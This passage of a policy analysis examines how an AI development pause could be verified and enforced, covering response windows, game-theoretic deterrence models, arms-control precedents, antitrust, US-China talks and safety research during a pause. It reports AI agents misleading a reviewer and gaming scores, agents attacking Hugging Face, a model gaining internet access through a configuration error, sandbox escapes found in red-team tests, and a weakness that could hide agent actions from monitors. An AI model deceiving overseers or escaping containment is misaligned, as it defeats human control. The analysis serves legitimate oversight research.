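Detecting a secret training run delays it only if somebody acts on the finding. A government has to accept the evidence, choose a response and carry it out before the violator gains what it wanted. The time available, called the response window, runs from the start of the secret work until a response would come too late.

In 1989, American officials assessed how to verify the START treaty on nuclear arms. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), they treated collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. Most research on monitoring AI deals only with collecting information.

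### Where the time goes

The table divides the time between the start of a violation and an effective answer into five parts. The durations are invented.

| Part of the delay | What takes the time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between checks | The cheat starts just after inspectors leave | 1 |
| Analysis | The verifier rules out a technical fault | 1 |
| Dispute | The accused party denies it or offers an explanation | 2 |
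| Decision | Leaders agree on a response | 1 |
| Effect | The response starts to work | 2 |
| Total | | 7 |

A one-month interval is too optimistic, because inspectors examine only a sample of the chips at each check. Shavit's standard was a 90 percent chance of catching a year-long run. With twelve monthly checks, each equally likely to catch the violation, that works out to about a 17 percent chance per check, so more than half of violators would get past the first three. Four months is a more realistic estimate, and it raises the total to ten. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes resident inspectors, who would shorten the interval considerably, at least at the sites they know about.

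Disputes can last much longer than two months. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but didn't leave the treaty until 2019. An AI developer would have plausible excuses too, such as inefficient software or a faulty replay. A government that learned of the run from a spy might also hesitate to show its evidence. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on military strategy, proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. They would then do much of their arguing before anyone was accused.

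### How quickly a rival could catch up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled how long the response window would be. In the model, two countries halt their work on AI capabilities but continue safety research, with the follower six months behind the leader. Gan asks how long the follower would take to catch up if it secretly resumed capabilities work while the leader did not.

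The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. In the simplest version,

follower's progress per month = a + δ × G,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of that gap that learning closes each month. Learning slows down as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. The follower therefore needs longer to catch a halted leader than the original lead suggests:

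catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

Here u = δG / a, the ratio of the follower's learning from the leader to its own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, u would be 0 and a six-month lead would last six months. If u is 3.9, the lead lasts twice as long, or 12 months.

Gan assumes the 12 months and the six-month lead, based on the AI Futures Project's judgment, and works backward to find that learning must then supply about 80 percent of the follower's progress. He adds his own analysis of what happens later in the pause, when the capability gap is unchanged but both countries have installed more chips. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a secret project would do its own research four times as fast after two years as at the start.

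| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The seven-month response in the earlier example would be fast enough until shortly after month 18, but the more realistic ten-month response would be fast enough only until about month 7.

Gan's follower, though, is the worst case, because it can secretly run its whole research program. That fits a government that has found a way to cheat on its declared chips. A project that had only hidden chips would be much slower. With 1 percent as many chips as the full program, its own research would run at a tenth of the speed, and the simple formula gives a catch-up time of about 28 months, though growing computing power would shorten that. An accurate chip count therefore makes violations easier to find and also gives more time to respond.

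### How much monitoring deters a cheat

Gan then asks whether two self-interested governments would accept an agreement and keep it. In his example, each government values a mutual pause at 2.5 and a race between them at 1.0. If one cheats and the other keeps waiting, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0.

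Monitoring changes this by turning up proof of a violation at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that it does so within a response window of w months is

1 − e^(−m × w).

If the proof comes in time, the other country resumes its own program and the cheat gets only the value of a race. To deter cheating, monitoring has to satisfy

m ≥ (1 / w) × ln[(V_cheat − V_race) / (V_pause − V_race)],

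where each V is the value of that outcome. But each country will pay only as much as it gains from having an agreement at all:

m ≤ (V_pause − V_race) / cost per unit of m.

The countries can cooperate while both conditions hold, that is, while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains. In the example, the logarithm is 0.383 and monitoring costs 27 per unit, so the countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, the response window must be at least 6.9 months to deter cheating. The window shrinks as chips accumulate, and at month 18.9 it falls below this minimum and the agreement can no longer hold.

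This requires surprisingly little monitoring. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, because a cheat would gain 0.7 by succeeding and lose 1.5 by failing. A government that cheated anyway would then succeed 68 percent of the time. To reduce its chance of success to 10 percent, monitoring would need to produce 0.19 findings a month, about 3.5 times as many as the countries in the example would pay for. People who expect governments to weigh the odds can accept the lower standard, but anyone who thinks a single successful breakout could be catastrophic will want something closer to the higher one.

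Racing is also a stable outcome, because if each government expects the other to cheat, both will. The model therefore shows only that an agreement could hold.

### What would change the result

The 18.9-month date follows from inputs that Gan mostly chose for illustration. He says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is just as uncertain. The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

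| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs one month to restart its program | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60 percent of the control in a race, not half | 2.9 |
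| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |
| The countries are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The calculation stops at month 31.8 of the planned 36. The countries could still afford the monitoring then, but the follower could no longer catch up before the pause ended on schedule. In this model, each month that the leader needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. A follower that had the leader's computing power but learned nothing from the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too short for an agreement to begin at the basic cost of monitoring, but at half that cost one could at least begin.

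China probably falls between the follower in Gan's main example and an equal of the leader. Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow. By the estimates cited earlier, the United States has nine to sixteen times China's computing power, which would put China at 6 to 11 percent. If Chinese researchers use their chips as productively as American researchers do, interpolating between Gan's results gives a catch-up time of about nine months and an agreement that ends between month 6 and month 10. This rough estimate suggests that 18.9 months is too generous for the case people care about most.

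The growth of computing power is the easiest input for a treaty to change. If no new chips arrived during the pause, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months and the agreement in Gan's example would have no closing date. His equations also imply that if computing power doubled once a year instead of twice, the window would stay above 6.9 months for more than 37 months, which is longer than the whole pause. Under Plan A's joint control of the chip supply, the two governments could limit production, but this would make AI scarcer and more expensive for customers. The model also assumes that research methods don't improve. If permitted experiments produced better methods, a secret project could use them on its existing chips.

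How long the leader has to respond also depends on what the follower gains by catching up. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the halted leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI better than top human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The shrinking window matters if even a temporary lead is useful, for example because the country ahead could disable its rival's computers. If only the final result counts, the leader has much longer to respond.

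### Three inspections or seven

Gan counts the resources that monitoring requires but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. In nuclear arms control, the risk of revealing such secrets sometimes mattered more than the money.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a seismologist. Each government was judging how much doubt it could accept. If there had been a hundred suspicious tremors a year, three visits would have covered 3 percent of them and seven would have covered 7 percent, so there was little technical reason to choose either number.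 The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and they never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

Every extra visit would have reassured Washington but also given it another chance to spy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses an enemy could exploit in a war. With less access, the inspected country keeps its secrets but its rival stays suspicious.

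The same conflict would arise in a data center. To confirm that a training run stayed under a threshold, a verifier might ask how many chips the operator has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what passes between them. The verifier could use the answers to work out how fast the country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better AI analysis makes violations easier to find, but it lets people infer more secrets from the same records. The inspected country also has to consider what future systems might extract from data its rival has stored. Politicians who oppose the treaty can point to the remaining doubt and demand more access, renewing the dispute over access.

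The War on the Rocks article therefore proposes that monitoring be "filterable," meaning that the inspected party can confirm what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, and that the equipment separates proof of compliance from all other information. The hashes, sealed rooms and zero-knowledge proofs described earlier are attempts at this. Nobody has shown that any of them works against a determined government, so the article treats filterability as a conjecture.

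The comparison with nuclear weapons holds for large clusters of chips as physical objects, and governments will have to accept a politically acceptable amount of doubt about them, as they did with missiles. The comparison works less well for how the chips are used. A missile silo has one purpose, but a data center has many, like biotechnology fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, partly because the same equipment can serve peaceful or military purposes.

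The strategic situation may differ even more. Some nuclear agreements worked because each side accepted that the other could destroy it, and a few hidden missiles would not have changed that. In AI, a country might turn a lead into lasting dominance, so it could have much more to gain by cheating. Unlike a limit on warheads, a limit on training runs also becomes less restrictive over time, because a permitted run produces a stronger model as methods improve.

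For these reasons War on the Rocks considers a weaker bargain, in which both countries keep developing AI but declare their large training runs and let each other monitor them. This would give each government warning of a rival's advance, though it wouldn't delay that advance. Governments could then prepare and would have less need to race out of fear of a surprise. A country that expected a permanent lead would have no reason to give its rival this warning, so the bargain is plausible only while neither side feels sure of winning.

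### Resuming, sanctions and shutdown

A country that detects a violation could resume its own program, which is the only response in Gan's model. This removes the gain from cheating if the threat is credible. The threat is credible in his example because a race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But a government that agreed to a pause because it thought racing might kill everyone would be reluctant to start racing again. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the example with those of his simulation, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting. The threat is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. It becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

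When he assumes a much lower chance of catastrophe in a race, 28 percent, the threat to resume development is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth too little to justify the monitoring beyond the first days. The threat therefore works best as a deterrent when both governments consider a race dangerous but survivable, which is an uncomfortably narrow range of beliefs to base a treaty on.

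A leader could also restart faster by keeping staff, code and data ready for the next run. Auditors would find it hard to tell these preparations from preparations to cheat.

Sanctions are less dangerous than a race but slower. The United States already imposes one kind by restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Commerce Department tightened these restrictions on November 16, 2026, including for chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington has therefore used part of its leverage before there is any agreement to enforce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may still buy under license because it is trying to build its own. New sanctions would not affect the chips China already has.

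Gan roughly estimates how much such pressure might achieve. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, adds 1.5 months to the 12-month catch-up time. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. Better protection for the leader's methods could therefore add more time than a moderate restriction on hardware. The United States could instead offer to relax its export controls as long as inspectors were satisfied and restore them after a violation. This would give China something to lose, but the extra chips would shorten the response window.

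A verifier can shut down a site fastest if it has access to the site. Plan A's remote shutdown software would end a forbidden run on declared chips within minutes. That would probably leave no time for a dispute, so a false alarm could be harmful. A secret data center wouldn't have this software, so its host government would have to close it. In the most worrying case, that government would have built the data center itself.

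Authorities can respond more forcefully to violations within a single country, but they have not yet given themselves much power to do so. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, the amount Anthropic spent on computing every half hour in the first half of 2026. California's government has recommended an emergency shutdown authority, which would be a much stronger response if legislators pass it.

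### Antitrust law and agreements among companies

American companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts apply it in two ways. If competitors make an agreement purely to limit output, it is illegal in itself, and a safety justification is unlikely to make it legal. If the restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration, judges apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

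The result could depend on how the companies design the agreement. A collective promise to slow capability development looks like a limit on output. A joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own schedule, looks much more like a collaboration, but it doesn't guarantee any delay. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint research only partial protection. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. The firm adds that companies would also have to consider trade secrets, their duties to shareholders and private lawsuits.

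Enforcement would probably be harder still. If a company broke the agreement, its competitors might want to punish it by jointly refusing to sell it chips or cloud services, but such a boycott could itself restrain trade. They also couldn't count on a court to enforce a contract it considered illegal. Without government help, each company's safest response to a violation would be to go back to full speed, which would end the agreement.

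Congress could remove much of the difficulty by imposing the limit itself or exempting a supervised agreement. Companies can take some measures without coordinating, such as admitting outside evaluators. Evaluators can discover that a company is moving faster than it promised, but its competitors would still need a lawful way to respond.

### The US-China dialogue

No antitrust law prevents the US and China from making an agreement, but so far they have agreed mainly to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of discussions about AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Officials discussed AI in September alongside trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the AI exchanges candid and constructive.

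When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI. They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, but the White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

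Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and in every major military operation. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying that AI should remain under human control. As of November 28, neither government had explained how the military promise would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

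None of this commits either country to a compute threshold, an inspection or a penalty. The incident channel could shorten a dispute, because officials who already know each other can ask for an explanation the same day. It would do less to reveal cheating, since each government decides what to report. Exchanging test methods might help the two sides agree on what makes a model dangerous, which they would need to do before they could write a limit.

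The talks also take place amid considerable mistrust. The new American chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to be ahead. Trump told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation." The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A realistic goal for that meeting would be to agree on what counts as a reportable incident. Inspecting each other's data centers would require more trust, or more fear, than either government has shown.

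## Using the time for safety research

Even a perfectly verified pause only postpones the danger from more capable models. It makes those models safer if researchers use the time to learn how to train, test and control them better. People disagree about how much researchers could learn during a pause.

### What researchers need besides time

Alignment research takes people, computing power, capable models to study, and a way to tell whether a method has worked. A pause could free engineers and chips from work on the next model, but that would help alignment research only if companies moved them to safety work rather than to products.

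Outsiders can only guess how much computing power safety research receives now, because the available figures are illustrative. The company in Dean and Larsen's example gives 4 percent of its compute to research with little effect on capabilities, and Li Gan, the economist who modeled the response window, assumes 5 percent for safety. Safety staff are also hard to count, since many people who make a model more reliable are also improving the product. Compute disclosures would give outsiders an audited figure for computing power.

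Some safety research needs little hardware. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods and try each one on a small model for about half an hour, using a single Nvidia H200. That chip calculates about as fast as an H100, so each trial used less than 10^19 FLOP, far too little to be monitored even under Scher and colleagues' treaty. At half an hour each, the study's 1,601 methods add up to about 800 hours on one chip, not counting the computing for the agents and for testing.

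Success in alignment research is much harder to test. Public tests can measure how often a model flatters its user or obeys an instruction hidden in a document, but no test can yet establish that a model would behave well if it had a real opportunity to escape human control. A model capable of escaping may also be able to recognize the test.

### How much a year might be worth

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates what a delay would gain at different rates of learning. His scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during that period if development runs at full speed. Many people would start with a much lower estimate. Gan cites forecasters who put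 the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces the danger in every later month:

danger = danger without safety knowledge × e^(−S).

Each month the stock grows by

σ × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)],

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research and σ is the amount learned in a month at the usual 5 percent share. Gan sets σ at 0.086. The first 0.5 represents what a company learns without dedicated compute, for instance by studying the models it has already released. The square root means that each extra chip helps less than the one before.

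A year at a 5 percent share adds 12 × 0.086, or about 1.03, to the stock, which multiplies later danger by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. At a 20 percent share, learning is 1.5 times as fast, so the factor falls to 0.21. The table extends the calculation to other shares and lower values of σ.

| Share of compute for safety | Speed of learning | Danger left after a year, σ = 0.086 | σ half as large | σ a tenth as large |
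|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 5 percent | 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 percent | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 55 percent | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| All | 2.7 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.75 |

If σ is a tenth of Gan's value, a company could use all its compute for safety research for a year and three quarters of the danger would still remain. How productive the research is therefore matters more than how much compute it gets.

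Nobody has measured σ. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that outside risk assessors and government caps would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He treated that arrangement as a 12-month pause and solved for the rate of learning that would produce that reduction. The factor of 0.36 therefore comes from a judgment about how much a safety regime would help, and citing it as evidence that delay works would be circular.

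The equations are more useful for finding out how unproductive the research would have to be before a pause became pointless. Gan values a month of delay at

m × A − w,

where m is the amount learned in that month, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of living with the existing models for another month. A total danger of 1.39 corresponds to the 75 percent chance, because the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−total danger). At the start of the 18 months, A is 1.39 and w is only 0.0024, so a month of delay is worthwhile if m is above about 0.0017, or 2 percent of the fitted rate. If learning stops altogether because researchers need stronger models, a year's pause raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to almost 76 percent. That year gains nothing, but by this measure it also does little harm.

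The result depends on pausing early. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when the models are strongest. By month 15.9, keeping those models running is so dangerous that a pause at the usual safety share would increase the total risk. The calculation also leaves out other harms of delay, such as postponed medicines.

### Whether researchers need stronger models

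Skeptics argue that researchers can't study problems that don't exist yet, and that a pause would stop developers from training the most informative models. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to keep working on a task for a long time. When staff began using it on a limited basis, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. If a pause had stopped OpenAI from training that model, its researchers would not have discovered those failures when they did.

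Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* bases a strategy on such discoveries. Developers would train a model, audit it with many methods, and look for the cause of any misbehavior. They would then return to an earlier stage of training, change what seemed to be wrong, and try again until the warning signs stopped. The essay defends trial and error on the grounds that nobody is likely to understand alignment well enough in the next few years to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed.

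But researchers still have much to learn from existing models. Scher and colleagues point out that people can still trick frontier models into giving forbidden answers, and that the models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Companies have plenty of work to do on these problems without a stronger model. Researchers could keep experimenting on existing models during a pause, and Amodei now thinks they could learn enough from those models to make an extra year or two valuable.

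Gan tested how the timing of a pause changes if stronger models make research more productive. He moved a 12-month pause to different points in his scenario and allocated 55 percent of compute to safety during the pause.

| Productivity of research on the strongest models | Early knowledge that still applies to them | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe, starting at once | Starting in the best month |
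|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last row, by three percentage points. But a threefold difference in productivity is fairly small. People who think present models reveal almost nothing about superintelligence are in effect assuming a much larger difference, so they would have more reason to wait.

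Scher and colleagues reply that waiting is risky because nobody can predict which model will be the first dangerous one. Once a company has trained that model, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. This is a good reason to stop somewhat early, but it doesn't determine how early.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

If AI systems could do alignment research, a one-year pause might produce much more than a year's worth of human work. An August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues is an early test of this idea.

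The researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and giving in to prompts designed to extract harmful help. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up. It then trained a model with 2 to 7 billion weights, sent the result to a separate program for scoring, and tried again after seeing the score. The agents could read one another's results, but they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

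The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large, but it was only partial. In two of the runs on agreeing with users, the agents' methods closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score.

For comparison, the study collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the research team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after about six hours on average.

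Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favors lucky ones. A single attempt was also likely to score badly, because a method received zero unless it improved the results on every test for the failure it targeted. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. With feedback, people would presumably have repaired some of those ideas. The cost difference is easier to interpret, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the study paid its human researchers $150.

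In a second experiment, which was closer to real development, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score to 65 percent on an audit covering the ten failures. The released version scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent was trying to raise this particular score, so the result doesn't mean that 60 hours of automated work can replace the rest of that training.

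Success in both experiments depended on having a test for each failure. Agents can't work on a failure that nobody has noticed, and they make slow progress on one that appears only after a model has worked for days. Chen and colleagues worry that capability research will speed up more than alignment research because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. If they are right, a limit on capability research that let alignment agents keep working would be more useful than a halt to both.

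The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported result. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Like the agents, the reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared their blind spots.

Scher and colleagues call relying on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble. They argue that the first AI systems with roughly human abilities may be unable to solve the alignment problem quickly, while more capable systems would be more dangerous to build. These systems might also be misaligned, and people would then be asking them to design the safeguards for their successors. The small cheats in Anthropic's study were easy to recognize because the rules were clear. An agent that slipped a subtle flaw into an open-ended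 theory of alignment would be much harder to catch.

Anthropic answers that researchers don't have to trust any single check, because a misaligned system at about human level would have to fool half a dozen different ones at once, including inspections of its internal workings and monitoring after its release. Anthropic concedes that this defense will probably fail against systems far better than humans at reasoning about AI safety, but hopes that human-level systems will have helped find better methods by then. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can safely use human-level AI to prepare for superintelligence.

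Scher and colleagues would give human researchers decades instead, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. That plan is also risky, since the agreement would have to last that long.

### Delay by one country alone

A country that pauses alone may let a less careful rival build a dangerous system first. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China, without worldwide enforcement, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

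Gan finds that a pause by the leader alone could still help, depending on whether its rival's program remains dangerous after the leader finishes. In his simulation, a full-speed race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety, the chance falls to 29 percent. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than top experts can end the danger from its rival's program. If the rival's program remains dangerous until it too is finished, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 percent.

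Safety research can help even then if it spreads. When Gan assumes that the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the 94 percent drops to 47 percent. A leader that worries about careless rivals therefore has a selfish reason to publish its safety findings, as long as they don't help much with capabilities.

An agreement could also require both countries to do the same safety research, with inspectors to confirm it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month joint pause, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk that cooperation carries in his agreement model. This makes cooperation more valuable, so each side has less to gain by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring. The agreement can then hold until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

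The extra six and a half months depend on an ideal case in which the follower's safety knowledge matches the leader's throughout the pause. Gan also applies a percentage from a simulation to a risk he chose for illustration. The gain would disappear if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 percent. Inspectors would have to confirm that both programs were doing useful work, which is harder than confirming that they used the required number of chips.

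### What companies did with their pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026 and has described some of what it did during the pauses. It suspended internal access to its long-running model after seeing the new failures, which it reported in July. Staff then used the failures to build new tests and improve how the model behaved on long tasks.

In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, have testers attack them, and extend its monitoring, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported, while the largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI wanted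 more evidence of alignment before going ahead with that run, and restarted it on August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

One concrete result is OpenAI's monitoring system, which is meant to alert staff to suspicious activity by an agent within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a serious alert, they are supposed to stop the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to inference.

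It didn't prevent another incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. During this pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and several ways to reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed what they found, tightened its network restrictions, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1.

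The September pause has ended, but outsiders know little about how well the repairs work. In a review earlier in the year, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

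In August, Anthropic initially said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment." But by the end of the month, Anthropic had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). On November 30, it announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. It is too early to judge that delay.

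These cases are weak evidence about a long pause. They show that a leading company can stop valuable work for days or weeks, find real faults and start again. But most of the known results from August and September concern containment (better barriers and alarms around the models). They are little help in judging whether a year would be enough to make the models themselves trustworthy. At Gan's fitted rate, 11 days of ordinary safety research would lower later danger by only 3 percent, though the engineers were repairing specific faults, which can be worth much more than an average week of research.

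### Tying a pause to safety work

A pause agreement could reserve compute for safety research, so that companies don't sell all the freed capacity to customers. In Gan's simulation with a racing follower, a 12-month pause leaves a 71 percent chance of catastrophe if all the leader's compute goes to customers, compared with 29 percent if the research compute goes to safety. Part of the difference arises because the follower overtakes the leader in the 71 percent case.

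Reserving compute for safety gets easier as computing power grows. In one of Gan's schedules, a company spends a year entirely on safety and then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so the same capability research takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. Even if researchers learn at only 69 percent of the fitted rate, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, which no company could survive without government support. At the full fitted rate, a schedule with 7.5 months of learning stays within the same monthly risk limit, and customers lose about 4 percent of the value of five years' service.

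Companies would also have to share what they learned. Otherwise, several of them might spend the year solving the same problem, and the least careful developer would benefit least from the research. Reporting a new kind of failure is especially useful, because once someone has built a test for it, other researchers and their AI agents can work on it.

### When a pause should end

A pause can end on a fixed date or when developers meet a condition. With a fixed date, everyone knows how long they have to wait and a temporary rule can't become permanent, but training resumes even if researchers have learned nothing. A condition requires evidence of safety before training resumes, but nobody can predict when researchers will produce it.

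Gan shows why regulators may be unable to promise both safety and a deadline. Suppose they allow 12 months of delay and limit the combined danger from all companies to about 5 percent a month. Without any safety knowledge, the strongest model in his scenario would pose 57 times that much danger, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all compute goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted rate, and the work takes about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months available (18 of normal development plus 12 of delay). At half the fitted rate, the work takes 34 months, so regulators would have to miss the deadline or accept more danger. They should decide which before the pause begins, because companies waiting to restart will put more pressure on them once it is underway.

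One possible condition for resuming training is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would have to convince outside assessors before it resumed training. The AI Futures Project has suggested a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by such assessors. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because if three companies each ran at it for a year, the combined chance of an existential catastrophe would be about 30 percent. Nobody knows how to measure this risk, and estimates from two honest teams of assessors might differ by a factor of ten.

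Scher and colleagues propose much stricter conditions. They suggest waiting for an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They think even five years might be too short. But a few committed skeptics could prevent a consensus indefinitely, so governments would have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

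Who decides that a pause can end matters as much as the conditions for ending it. OpenAI set the conditions for ending its own pauses and judged for itself that it had met them. That may be reasonable for a company repairing its own systems, but a rival that had stopped work in return would want someone else to decide.

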